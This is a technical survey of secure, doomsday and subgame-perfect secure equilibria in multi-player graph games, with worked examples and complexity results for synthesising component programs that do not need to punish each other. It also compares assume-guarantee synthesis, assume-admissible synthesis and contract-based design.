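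Every doomsday equilibrium is an SSE, because a coalition that makes an outsider lose also makes all its own members lose. The converse is false, since an SSE requires only that at least one member of such a coalition loses. In the trading protocol, for example, when Capucine helps Adélaïde, the payoffs are (1,0,0), so Capucine loses but Adélaïde still wins. The trading game has no doomsday equilibrium at all. Everyone can win only if items change hands, and some item must reach its addressee first. If the addressee and the third agent stop sending at that moment, the addressee wins and the sender loses.

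The stricter condition is easier to compute with, since it does not depend on who deviated and so needs no list D. For objectives that depend only on what happens infinitely often, the algorithm has two steps:

1. For each player, find the vertices from which that player alone can guarantee that either they win or everyone loses.
2. Look for a path that stays within all these sets and satisfies every objective.

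This takes polynomial time for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, while finding an SSE is PSPACE-hard even with co-Büchi objectives. Deciding whether a doomsday equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for safety objectives. For parity objectives, the problem is in PSPACE and is NP-hard and coNP-hard.

Doomsday equilibria also remain computable when the players see only part of the game, and the problem is then EXPTIME-complete. Assume-guarantee synthesis is undecidable in that setting unless the designer limits the processes' memory. The difference arises because the second condition for a doomsday equilibrium concerns each player's strategy separately, against all the others together.

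Brice and colleagues assume that everyone sees everything. They justify this for attackers by arguing that a protocol should not depend on keeping the agents' moves secret, because an attacker might guess them correctly. They concede that this argument does not cover honest agents. If honest agents see only part of the game, an algorithm that constructs an SSE may produce a protocol that tells them to react to events they cannot observe.

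## Games in which players pay costs: reaching a target quickly and long-run averages

With a win-or-lose objective, a message that arrives after two steps counts the same as one that arrives after two million. To tell them apart, a designer can give each player a cost to keep low or a reward to keep high. The definition of a secure equilibrium carries over directly, with each player caring first about their own cost or reward and, if that stays the same, preferring the other player to do worse.

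### Two routes to one target

Suppose a player's cost is the number of moves until the token first reaches that player's target, or infinity if it never does. Player 1 owns the starting vertex and chooses between two routes, while player 2 has no choices. Both routes reach player 1's target after two moves. The left route reaches player 2's target after three moves and the right route after five, so the costs are (2,3) on the left and (2,5) on the right. Both routes are Nash equilibria because player 1's cost is 2 either way. Only the right route is secure, because player 1 could switch from left to right and raise player 2's cost without raising their own.

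Now let player 2 own the first vertex of the right route and add a detour there, which delays player 1's arrival until the fourth move. The result depends on what the detour costs player 2:

| Player 1 goes | Player 2's plan on the right | Costs | Secure if the detour costs (4,5)? | Secure if the detour costs (4,7)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | take the detour | (2,3) | yes | yes |
| left | go straight on | (2,3) | no: player 1 goes right | no: player 1 goes right |
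| right | go straight on | (2,5) | no: player 2 takes the detour | yes |
| right | take the detour | (4,5) or (4,7) | no: player 1 goes left | no: player 1 goes left |

If the detour adds nothing to player 2's cost, (2,3) is the only secure outcome, because player 1 no longer gains anything by going right and player 2 saves two moves. If the detour adds two moves to player 2's cost, (2,3) and (2,5) are both secure, but (2,3) relies on player 2 threatening to take the detour, which would raise player 2's own cost from 5 to 7.

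### Threats that a player would not carry out

Such a threat can even hurt the player who makes it. *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which player 1 can take a longer path, with costs (3,∞) for players 1 and 2, or hand the token to player 2. Player 2 can then move it to a vertex that is a target for both, with costs (2,2), or to a dead end, with costs (∞,∞). If player 2 plans to choose the dead end, player 1 takes the longer path, and player 2 never reaches a target. This is a secure equilibrium, although (2,2) is better for both.

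Threats can also make the players waste time. In another game, player 1 can keep the token on the starting vertex for as long as they like before passing it to player 2, who can move it to a common target or send it back. For every n, there is a secure equilibrium in which both players pay n + 1. In this equilibrium, player 2 moves the token to the target only if player 1 has spent exactly n turns on the starting vertex, and otherwise sends it back.

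Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium after every history, which excludes these threats. A finished program's threat may still be credible, because the program will carry it out whatever the cost to itself. But Brihaye and colleagues give another reason for requiring subgame perfection. If the designer does not know the system's starting state or what has already happened, the program should behave sensibly from any point.

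They therefore define a *subgame perfect secure equilibrium*, a profile that is a secure equilibrium after every history. In the game with the expensive detour, only (2,5) remains, because player 2 would go straight on once the token reached the detour. In the game with the free detour, (2,3) remains, because player 2's hostile second preference makes player 2 willing to take the detour.

A profile can be both secure and subgame perfect without meeting the combined definition. Suppose player 1 chooses between a path with costs (2,∞) and a vertex where player 2 chooses between (2,2) and (∞,2). Player 1 takes the path, and player 2 plans to choose (2,2) if the vertex is reached. Neither player can improve on the outcome under the lexicographic order, so the profile is secure. It is also subgame perfect, because player 2's cost is 2 under either choice. But if player 1 moves to player 2's vertex,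 the plan is not secure from there, because player 2 could choose (∞,2) and raise player 1's cost without changing its own.

### Why two players always have such an equilibrium

Brihaye and colleagues prove that every two-player game of this kind has a subgame perfect secure equilibrium. They build it from finite games:

1. Write the game as a tree of all possible histories and cut it off after n moves. Working backwards from the ends of the tree, with each player choosing by the lexicographic order, gives a subgame perfect secure equilibrium σⁿ of the finite game.
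2. There are only finitely many ways to play the first d moves, so at least one of them occurs in infinitely many of the profiles σⁿ. Extending it step by step to larger d gives a profile σ* for the infinite game. For every d, σ* agrees with some σⁿ on the first d moves, where n is at least d.
3. Suppose that after some history a player could deviate from σ* and reach their own target sooner, at move d. The same deviation would be an improvement in a σⁿ that agrees with σ* up to move d, which is impossible.
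4. Suppose instead that player 1 could keep their own cost and delay player 2. The deviation would also delay player 2 in a σⁿ that agrees with σ* for long enough. It could fail to be an improvement there only if player 1 never reached the target under σ* but did under σⁿ. Once player 2 has arrived, however, either player 1 can force a visit to their own target, which contradicts step 3, or player 2 can prevent one forever. In σⁿ, player 2 would then prevent it, because hurting player 1 no longer costs anything.

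The proof does not show how much memory the strategies need, and Brihaye and colleagues did not see how to extend it to more players. Without the hostile preference, steps 1 to 3 are enough to prove that subgame perfect equilibria exist for any number of players. This also holds if every edge has its own positive cost for each player, such as the energy a move uses.

### More than two players

Earlier work had shown that two players always have an ordinary secure equilibrium with finite memory. For more players, Brihaye and colleagues left existence open but gave an algorithm that decides it for any given game. With k players and |V| vertices, the algorithm cuts the game off after 2k|V| + 3|V| moves and looks for a secure equilibrium of the finite game that meets two conditions. Any target the play reaches must be reached within the first 2k|V| moves. A player who deviates must be able to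 tell, at most |V| moves after the last of these targets is reached, that the deviation was not profitable.

Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the infinite game has a secure equilibrium, and it can then be extended to a secure equilibrium of the infinite game that uses finite memory. With three players and ten vertices, the shortened game ends after 90 moves. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of moves, so the algorithm needs exponential space. The algorithm can also decide whether there is a secure equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given limit.

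The hard part of the proof is shortening plays that contain seemingly useless loops. For Nash equilibria one can cut a loop out, but a loop may be what makes an equilibrium secure. In one example, players 1 and 2 start on their own targets, so all they still want is to delay player 3. The play contains a loop, and player 3 reaches the target after five moves. Without the loop, player 3 would need only three, and player 1 would then prefer a direct road that takes four. Brihaye and colleagues therefore cut out a loop only if at least |V| moves follow it before the next new target is reached, and they change how the other players punish deviations.

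Secure equilibria exist for any number of players in games where each player tries to reach a target quickly. To prove this, one can replace each finite cost c by 1 − 1/(c + 1) and an infinite cost by 1. Reaching a target very late then costs almost as much as never reaching it, so the new costs are continuous as well as bounded. The continuity theorem of De Pril and colleagues therefore gives a secure equilibrium for the new costs. It is also one for the original costs, because every player ranks the outcomes as before. A result of Brihaye and colleagues then implies that a secure equilibrium with finite memory exists.

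### Rewards on every edge

Many systems have no target to reach and have to perform well for as long as they run. Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin (2014), in *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games*, put a pair of rewards on every edge, one for each of two players, who want high payoffs. They consider six ways of turning an infinite sequence of rewards into a payoff. The table applies each to the sequence 5, 0, 1, 3, 1, 3, … and gives the 2014 results:

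| Payoff | Meaning | Example | Time to construct a secure equilibrium | Deciding whether one exists within given payoff bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sup | largest reward | 5 | polynomial | polynomial |
| inf | smallest reward | 0 | polynomial | polynomial |
| lim sup | largest reward that keeps recurring | 3 | polynomial | polynomial |
| lim inf | smallest reward that keeps recurring | 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
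| mean payoff | long-run average | 2 | pseudo-polynomial | NP ∩ co-NP |
| discounted sum, λ = ½ | (1 − λ) times the sum of λᵏ · (reward at step k) | about 2.92 | pseudo-polynomial | unknown |

*Pseudo-polynomial* means that the time is polynomial in the size of the graph and the values of the rewards, so it can be exponential in the number of digits in the rewards. The running average may not converge, so Bruyère and colleagues treat two versions of the long-run average, the lowest and the highest value that the running average keeps coming close to.

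A secure equilibrium always exists for each of the six payoffs. The theorems of De Pril and colleagues cover five of them, but not the mean payoff, which can take infinitely many values and does not depend on any finite part of the play.

The proof uses one zero-sum game for each player. In player 1's game, player 1 tries to get the best payoff pair in their lexicographic order, and player 2 tries to make it as bad as possible. The value of a vertex is the pair that player 1 can guarantee from there. Bruyère and colleagues prove the existence of a secure equilibrium under two conditions:

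- In each of the two games, both players have memoryless optimal strategies that work from every vertex.
- Adding a finite history to the front of a play changes a player's payoff from p to a + b·p, where a and b depend only on the history and b is positive.

The players then use the same kind of threat as in the finite-range theorem. Each follows the optimal strategy from their own game, and if one leaves the agreed play at a vertex v, the other prevents the deviator from doing better than the value of v. The second condition ensures that the history before v does not reverse the comparison between staying and leaving.

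Since the strategies are memoryless, the agreed play is a path that ends in a cycle. Each player only has to remember the current position on this path and who deviated, which takes at most |V| + 2 memory states. The conditions fail for inf and sup, but recording in each vertex the smallest or largest rewards so far turns these games into lim inf and lim sup games. This raises the bound to |V|·|E|² + 3, where |E| is the number of edges. The proof also covers two players with different kinds of payoff if both conditions still hold. They can fail if player 1's payoff is a long-run average and player 2's is a discounted sum. Suppose player 1 can stay on a vertex with reward 0 for both players or move to one that gives both players reward 1 at every step from then on. Player 1's average is 1 however late the move comes, and each delay lowers player 2's payoff, so player 1 always prefers to move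 later. But never moving gives player 1 only 0, so no secure equilibrium exists.

### Asking for particular payoffs

A designer usually wants an equilibrium in which both payoffs are good enough. Bruyère and colleagues show that a play is the outcome of a secure equilibrium exactly when, from each vertex on it, each player's payoff from the rest of the play is at least the value of that vertex for that player. For payoffs that do not depend on how the play begins, the algorithm tries every choice of the highest value that each player meets along the play. It deletes the vertices with higher values and looks for a path through the remaining ones that reaches these values and stays within the bounds. For mean payoffs, this search amounts to solving linear inequalities about how often the path uses each edge.

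An equilibrium with exactly the required payoffs may need infinite memory. Suppose each player owns one vertex. Each step a player stays there gives the *other* player a reward of 2, and moving to the other vertex gives neither player anything. Payoffs are long-run averages, and the designer requires at least 1 for each player. With finite memory, the play ends up repeating a fixed cycle. If the cycle never changes vertices, one player gets 0. Otherwise a fixed share of the steps earns nothing, so the two averages add up to less than 2. With infinite memory, the players can reach (1,1) by staying n steps on each vertex in turn and increasing n forever. This is secure, because if one player leaves the schedule, the other never stays again and the deviator's average falls to 0. Players with finite memory can still come as close to (1,1) as they like.

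For mean payoffs, the difficult step is computing the values. The problem is in NP ∩ co-NP because players need no memory, as Ohlmann recalls in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (2026), so a strategy is a short proof for either answer. In March 2026, Ohlmann still knew of no deterministic algorithm that took less than exponential time. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites a quasipolynomial algorithm that OpenAI released in September, and the polynomial algorithm of Lu and colleagues followed in November.

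It also solves the lexicographic games. Each edge gets the single reward M·r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the two players' rewards, which we can take to be whole numbers. Memoryless strategies lead to a cycle of at most |V| edges, so two different averages differ by at least 1/|V|². If R is the largest absolute reward and M is greater than 2R|V|², any difference in player 1's average outweighs any difference in player 2's. The new rewards can be very large, but as in the translation from parity games, their size doesn't add steps to the new algorithm. Both mean-payoff entries in the table therefore become polynomial.

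### The obstacle with discounted sums

For discounted sums, finding the path is difficult, but one can find the values by solving two ordinary discounted games in turn. The first finds the best payoff that player 1 can guarantee. The second keeps only the moves that are optimal in the first and determines player 2's payoff.

Bruyère and colleagues show this with a game in which the players take turns. On each turn, the player moving chooses a or b, either of which may be negative, and that amount is transferred from player 2 to player 1. A player can also quit, after which both get −c at every step. If c is large enough, every infinite schedule of transfers is the outcome of a secure equilibrium, because each player would quit if the other departed from it. The payoffs from such a schedule are always (x, −x), so asking whether a secure equilibrium gives these payoffs for a particular x means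 asking whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has exactly a given discounted sum.

The paper requires only that c be greater than |a| and |b|, which is not enough. For example, if a = 1, b = −1, c = 2 and λ = ½, a player who would otherwise receive −1 forever does better by taking 1 once and then −2 forever, which gives −½. With these values of a, b and λ, any c above 3 makes the argument work.

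This question about sequences is the *target discounted-sum problem*, which Raskin was the first to raise, according to *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025). It was still unknown whether an algorithm can always answer it in September 2026, when *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) solved a version with chance. Brice shows that finding Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria within payoff bounds is at least as hard as this problem, so the difficulty does not come from the hostile preference. For these two concepts, a known procedure always stops when no suitable equilibrium exists but may run forever when one does.

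### There may be no best secure outcome

In two-player games with win-or-lose objectives, one secure outcome is always best for both players. This is not always true when payoffs are numbers. In the game with the expensive detour, (2,3) costs player 1 the same as (2,5) and costs player 2 less, but player 1 ranks (2,5) higher because player 2 pays more. Which outcome is best therefore depends on whether one compares the costs themselves or the players' lexicographic rankings.

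Other games have no best outcome in either sense. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 then either lets the token through or traps it where neither player can reach a target. If the token gets through, the costs are (2,3) on the left and (3,2) on the right. If player 2 plans to trap the token only on the left, player 1 goes right, and (3,2) is secure. If player 2 plans to trap it only on the right, (2,3) is secure. With win-or-lose objectives, both outcomes would be (1,1), so neither player would prefer one to the other.

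Subgame perfection determines the outcome here, because player 2 would let the token through on either side and player 1 would go left. It does not single out an outcome in the game where each player can reward the other by staying. After a deviation, both players can move away from their own vertex at every turn, which is itself a secure equilibrium and therefore a credible threat. Any division in which both averages are positive and add up to at most 2 is therefore the outcome of a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium, including divisions that give almost everything to one player. Some other games with long-run averages have no subgame-perfect secure equilibrium, because they lack even an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium.

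## Specifications that each component can meet on its own

A secure equilibrium fixes one strategy for each player, so each team has to build exactly that strategy, including how it reacts when another component departs from the plan. Brenguier and colleagues show that this can turn out badly, using the example of a scheduler and a device driver. The driver requests two tasks. It must go on making requests forever but may not repeat one that is still waiting. The scheduler must run task 1 within three rounds of a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after one, and never both at once.

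In one solution that meets all the conditions of assume-guarantee synthesis, the driver and scheduler follow a single sequence of events: request 1, run task 1, request 2, wait, run task 2, and so on. If the driver ever deviates, for example by requesting task 2 first, the scheduler never runs a task again. If the scheduler deviates, the driver requests both tasks at every step. This behavior is undesirable in an operating system, even though both specifications are reasonable.

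Nayak and Schmuck add that synthesis tools tend to produce small strategies that pursue their goal directly, and that this encourages immediate punishment. In the Büchi game with a shutdown vertex, for example, a single fault can lead to permanent shutdown. Under the pair of specifications they propose instead, each team can choose any program that meets its own specification, without knowing which program the other team has chosen.

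### A promise instead of a punishment

Their first example has five vertices:

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | player 2 | v2 or v3 |
| v1 | no choice | v0 |
| v2 | player 2 | v3 or v4 |
| v3 | player 1 | v1, v2 or v4 |
| v4 | no choice | stays on v4 |

Player 1's specification φ1 is to visit v1 infinitely often, and player 2's specification φ2 is to visit v2 infinitely often. The graph is that of the 2004 Büchi game with the vertices renamed and the two targets exchanged. The exchange makes the game much easier because each player's shortcut, which skipped the other's target in the 2004 game, now skips only the player's own. Player 1's shortcut goes from v3 to v2, and player 2's goes from v0 to v3. Nayak and Schmuck describe how the players punish each other's shortcuts, but their description fits the targets of the 2004 game.

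With the new targets, a player can hurt the other only by moving to v4, where both fail. Let ψ1 be the promise that player 1 never moves from v3 to v4, and ψ2 the promise that player 2 never moves from v2 to v4. The new specifications are

φ1* = ψ1 ∧ (ψ2 ⇒ φ1) and φ2* = ψ2 ∧ (ψ1 ⇒ φ2).

Player 1 must keep the promise ψ1 whatever happens, and must also reach the original goal if player 2 keeps ψ2. Nayak and Schmuck call such a pair a *most general winning secure equilibrium* if it meets three requirements:

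- It is *general*: a play satisfies both new specifications exactly when it satisfies both original ones.
- It is *realizable*: each player has a strategy that meets their new specification whatever the others do.
- It is *secure*: if each player picks any such strategy, the result is a winning secure equilibrium.

The pair above is general because a play that satisfies φ1* and φ2* keeps both promises and therefore satisfies φ1 and φ2. Conversely, a play that satisfies φ1 and φ2 never enters v4, so it keeps both promises.

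Player 1's specification is realizable because player 1 can always move from v3 to v1. If player 2 never moves to v4, the token keeps returning to v3, and player 1 succeeds. Player 2 can always move from v0 to v2 and from v2 to v3. If player 1 never moves to v4, the token returns to v2 either directly or through v1 and v0.

To check security, suppose that player 2 meets φ2* while player 1 does something unexpected and still succeeds. The token can't have entered v4, so player 1 has kept ψ1, and φ2* then guarantees that player 2 succeeds too. The same argument works with the roles exchanged.

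The players now have a lot of freedom. Player 1 may move from v3 to v2 ten times before each visit to v1, and player 2 may skip v2 any number of times before returning to it. Neither program needs a rule for punishing the other.

### Finding the promises

To compute the promises, Nayak and Schmuck rely on Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*. Given one player's goal, that method computes an assumption about how another player behaves, with three properties:

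- It is *sufficient*: the first player can win if the other obeys the assumption.
- It is *implementable*: the other player can always obey it, so the first player can't win merely by making the assumption false.
- It is *permissive*: it allows every play on which the goal holds.

Earlier methods did not ensure the last property. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a system needs the token to stay within v1 and v2 from some point on, and its environment chooses the moves at v1. An older algorithm returns the assumption that if the token keeps visiting v1, the environment moves it to v2 infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient, but it rules out staying at v1 forever, which the environment's own specification requires. The permissive assumption is only that the environment stops taking the edge that leaves v1 and v2.

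Anand and colleagues build every assumption from three kinds of rule. Some edges must never be taken, and others may be taken only finitely often. Under the third kind, if the token visits the starting points of a group of edges infinitely often, the player must also take some edge of the group infinitely often. In parity games, this third kind of rule can be limited to plays that visit certain vertices infinitely often. Computing the assumptions takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of vertices.

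Nayak and Schmuck turn the method around and compute an assumption about each player for that player's *own* goal. It rules out the behaviour by which a player would spoil their own success even if everyone else helped. Write ψ−i for the promises of all players except i. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start without any promises.
2. Set φi* = ψi ∧ (ψ−i ⇒ φi) for each player i. If every player can meet φi* alone from the starting vertex, return these specifications.
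3. Otherwise, compute a permissive assumption about each player i for the goal ψ−i ∧ φi, and add it to ψi.
4. If no promise has changed, give up. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Step 3 uses "and" where step 2 uses "if" because the others could satisfy the goal ψ−i ⇒ φi by breaking their promises ψ−i. The assumption would then not have to restrict player i at all.

### The algorithm on a second game

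In the second example, the token starts on v0, which belongs to player 2, who can keep it there or move it to v1 or v3. Player 1 can move it from v1 to v0, v2 or v5, and from v3 to v0 or v4. Once the token reaches v2, v4 or v5, it stays there. Player 1 succeeds only if it reaches v5, and player 2 succeeds if it reaches v4 or v5.

| Round | Player 1's promises | Player 2's promises | Can player 1 meet φ1*? | Can player 2 meet φ2*? |
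|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | no: player 2 can stay on v0 | no: player 1 can keep returning to v0 |
| 2 | never v1 to v2 or v3 to v4; v1 to v0 only finitely often | v0 to v0 only finitely often | no: player 2 can keep moving to v3 | yes, by moving to v1 |
| 3 | the same | v0 to v0 and v0 to v3 only finitely often | yes | yes |

After the first round, player 1 promises not to enter v2 or v4, where it can no longer succeed, and not to keep returning from v1 forever. Player 2 promises only not to stay on v0 forever, since moving to v3 might still lead to v4. In the second round, the algorithm takes into account that player 1 will never move to v4. Visiting v3 forever is therefore useless to player 2, so player 2 promises not to do that either. In the third round, player 1 can go to v5 as soon as the token reaches v1, and player 2 can rely on player 1 to do so eventually.

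Each player must keep their own promises unconditionally. If the specifications were instead ψ2 ⇒ (ψ1 ∧ φ1) and ψ1 ⇒ (ψ2 ∧ φ2), player 2 could alternate between v3 and v1. Player 1 could return from v1 to v0 whenever player 2 had visited v3 since the last visit to v1, and otherwise go to v5. Each strategy would meet its weaker specification against every opponent. Together, however, they would keep the token circling forever, so both players would break their promises and neither φ1 nor φ2 would hold. φ1* rules out player 1's strategy because it requires ψ1 unconditionally.

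The same algorithm can handle an adversarial environment by treating it as an extra player whose specification always holds. If the designers assume something about the environment, they can use that assumption as the extra player's specification instead. The system's programs then can't succeed merely by preventing the environment from behaving as assumed.

### Why the result is secure, and what the algorithm misses

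Because every assumption is permissive, two properties hold throughout the algorithm. First, a play that satisfies all the original specifications keeps all the promises, which makes the result general. Second, if player i succeeds while the others keep their promises, player i has kept its own too. A player who breaks a promise while the others keep theirs therefore fails without anyone having to punish it. To see why the result is secure with two players, suppose player 1 deviates and still succeeds. Player 2's strategy keeps ψ2, so player 1 has kept ψ1, and φ2* then ensures that player 2 succeeds.

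This also limits what the algorithm can find. With the original targets of the Büchi game, player 1 needs v2 and player 2 needs v1. The algorithm finds only the promises not to move to v4. Player 1 can keep that promise and still move between v3 and v2 forever, so player 1 meets its goal and player 2 doesn't. The promises don't change in the next round, so the algorithm fails. Yet the game has a winning secure equilibrium, in which player 2 threatens to move to v4. The algorithm can't use this threat because moving to v4 doesn't help player 2 meet its own goal.

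The definition itself does not exclude threats. With two players, any winning secure equilibrium gives a pair of specifications that meet all three requirements. The first, φ1*, holds if both players succeed, or if player 2 is the first to leave the equilibrium play and player 1 succeeds whenever player 2 does. The second, φ2*, is the same with the roles exchanged. Only one player can be the first to leave, so φ1* and φ2* both hold exactly when both players succeed. The equilibrium strategies meet these specifications, and any strategies that meet them are retaliating.

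In the Büchi game with its original targets, each player has only one safe way to play under these specifications. If player 1 leaves the cooperative cycle first, player 2 can move to v4, and φ1* fails. The same holds for player 2, so every pair of correct programs follows the same cycle. The specifications count as "most general" because they allow every play on which both players succeed, even though a program can safely follow only one of these plays. The freedom in Nayak and Schmuck's examples comes from the kind of promises their algorithm computes, so a designer who wants that freedom should not rely on the definition alone.

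### A version that always stops

The algorithm may run forever. From the second round on, the goal in step 3 includes the other players' promises, so it is no longer a parity objective on the original graph. The algorithm has to build a larger graph on which the goal is a parity objective, and the next promises may then depend on that graph's vertices. The set of plays that keep the promises shrinks each round, but it can be infinite and so may never stop shrinking.

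Nayak and Schmuck avoid this by dropping the rules about groups of edges and keeping only two kinds of promise: never to take an edge, and to take an edge only finitely often. A promise then consists of two lists of edges in the original graph. Each edge can join each list only once, so at most 2|E| rounds can change anything, where |E| is the number of edges.

The restricted promises also make each round cheaper. To check whether player i can meet φi*, the algorithm turns the question into an ordinary parity game:

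- It deletes the edges that player i has promised never to take.
- In the middle of each edge that player i may take only finitely often, it inserts a vertex with an odd priority that overrides all others.
- In the middle of each edge that another player may take only finitely often, it inserts a vertex with the strongest even priority, so player i wins if the other player keeps taking it.
- If another player takes an edge they promised never to take, the token moves to a second copy of the graph, where player i only has to keep their own promises.

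The new graph has at most 2(|V| + |E|) vertices. Nayak and Schmuck give a running time exponential in the number of priorities and note that a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games would improve it. With the 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, the whole computation takes polynomial time.

The restricted version still returns only correct results, because the proof requires the promises to be permissive but doesn't require them to be sufficient. However, it can miss solutions. Suppose player 1 repeatedly chooses between running a backup and doing other work, player 2 has no choices, and both specifications require backups to recur forever. In the full algorithm, player 1 promises to choose the backup infinitely often, and the algorithm stops in the second round. The restricted version can't express this promise. It can't forbid other work either, since player 1 may do as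 much of it as they like between backups, so it stops without finding a solution. The restriction loses no solutions for co-Büchi objectives, such as those in the second game, because their permissive assumptions never need groups of edges.

Nayak and Schmuck report no experiments, but they state that the restricted version solves both of their examples and the mutual exclusion problem. Anand and colleagues tested the method that computes the assumptions. On examples from a yearly competition for synthesis tools, their program SIMPA was faster than earlier methods and produced better assumptions. They also tested it on an arbiter that grants two clients access to a resource and can work only if the clients restrict their behaviour. SIMPA found assumptions similar to those researchers usually write by hand, but less restrictive.

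### Relying on sensible strategies instead

Assume-admissible synthesis, the rule of Brenguier and colleagues for choosing programs separately, is based on the assumption that the other teams will use *admissible* strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every combination of opponents' strategies that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. Each player needs an admissible strategy that succeeds against all admissible strategies of the others.

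In the scheduler example, an admissible driver never repeats a waiting request and always makes a new one eventually, because otherwise it would violate its own specification. The scheduler can then run task 1 first if both requests arrived together, and otherwise run each task three rounds after its request. This rule works with every admissible driver, and the components don't have to agree on a sequence of events.

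To find admissible strategies, Brenguier and colleagues give each vertex a value for each player: 1 if the player can succeed alone from there, 0 if the player needs help, and −1 if success is impossible. An admissible strategy never makes a move that lowers its owner's value. Avoiding such moves doesn't guarantee admissibility, since a player who needs the token to visit a neighbouring vertex could keep it where it is forever without lowering the value. While the value stays at 0, an admissible strategy must therefore either succeed or keep giving the other players chances to help. Deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete for *Muller* objectives, which specify the sets of vertices that may recur. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the approach to games in which the players move at the same time.

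Assume-admissible synthesis finds no solution for the second game. Player 1's only admissible strategy moves from v1 to v5 and from v3 to v0. For player 2, always moving to v3 is admissible. This strategy succeeds against any player 1 who would move from v1 to v2 and who returns from v3 to v0 a finite number of times before moving to v4, while every strategy that moves to v1 at some point fails against some such player 1. But if player 2 always moves to v3 and player 1 plays its admissible strategy, the token goes back and forth between v0 and v3 forever, so player 1 fails.

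Player 2's strategy is admissible only because player 1 might act against their own interest. If we rule that out, a strategy that moves to v1 dominates it. According to *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015), the rule of Brenguier and colleagues corresponds roughly to the first round of repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies. In this game, a second round would be enough to remove the useless visits to v3, which player 2 also gives up in the second round of Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm.

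Nayak and Schmuck mention that there are also games in which only assume-admissible synthesis succeeds, but they don't give one. In one such game, player 2 chooses between *a*, where both players succeed, and *w*, where player 1 chooses between *b*, where only player 2 succeeds, and *c*, where neither does. Moving to *w* is dominated, because player 2 succeeds for certain at *a* but fails at *w* if player 1 chooses *c*. So player 2's only admissible strategy is to choose *a*, and both players succeed whatever player 1 plans to do at *w*.

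Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm fails on this game in the first round. Player 1 can't succeed alone, since player 2 might move to *w*. Player 1 makes no promise because it has nothing left to spoil at *w*, and player 2 makes none because player 1 might choose *b*. However, the game has a winning secure equilibrium, in which player 1 threatens to choose *c*.

All four games in this comparison have a winning secure equilibrium, and each combination of results occurs once:

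| Game | Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm | Assume-admissible synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi game, targets exchanged | solution | solution |
| Büchi game, original targets | none | none |
| Game with v5 | solution | none |
| Game with *a* and *w* | none | solution |

With the original targets of the Büchi game, assume-admissible synthesis fails because always moving from v3 to v2 is admissible for player 1.

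Brenguier and colleagues prove that in two-player games, assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution whenever assume-admissible synthesis does, though the programs may have to change. In the game with *a* and *w*, for example, a profile in which player 1 plans to choose *b* meets the assume-admissible conditions but is not secure, because player 2 could move to *w* and make player 1 fail without doing worse itself. With three players, assume-admissible synthesis can succeed where assume-guarantee synthesis fails. This can happen when two players can together harm the third and still succeed, but only through moves that are dominated for at least one of them.

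An assume-admissible program may fail if another team ships a program that is worse than it could be. With Nayak and Schmuck's specifications, it doesn't matter why the other team chose its program, as long as the program meets its new specification.

### Contracts between components

Engineers also write such specifications by hand, as *contracts*. A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G, and a component fulfils it if G holds whenever A does. Unlike φ1*, such a contract requires nothing of the component once A fails.

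In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) compute with contracts whose assumptions and guarantees describe behaviour over time. Their *composition* combines the contracts of connected components into one contract for the whole. Their *quotient* takes a contract for the whole and one for an existing component, and computes what the missing component has to do. Both results should mention only the variables at the boundary, but eliminating the others exactly can produce a formula outside the class they work with, so they accept a result that is sound but may be less precise.

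One example is an emergency brake. A supervisor sends the vehicle a speed command every second, and the vehicle's contract guarantees that its speed one step later is within 0.5 metres per second of the command. The vehicle must never drive so fast that it would come within 1 metre of an obstacle in the next second. It must also reach at least 1.5 metres per second infinitely often when the road is clear. With the vehicle's contract fixed, these requirements become conditions on the supervisor. It is enough that the command never exceeds d − 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is d metres away, and that it reaches at least 2 metres per second infinitely often when the road is clear.

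This work does not model the components as players, so a contract can be consistent even if one component could break it and harm another without harming itself. Nayak and Schmuck's specifications rule this out, but their method requires every component to see the entire state, whereas the contracts of Narter and colleagues mention only what crosses the boundary. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) and *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (2025) continue the research on permissive strategies, and both cite the assumptions of Anand and colleagues.
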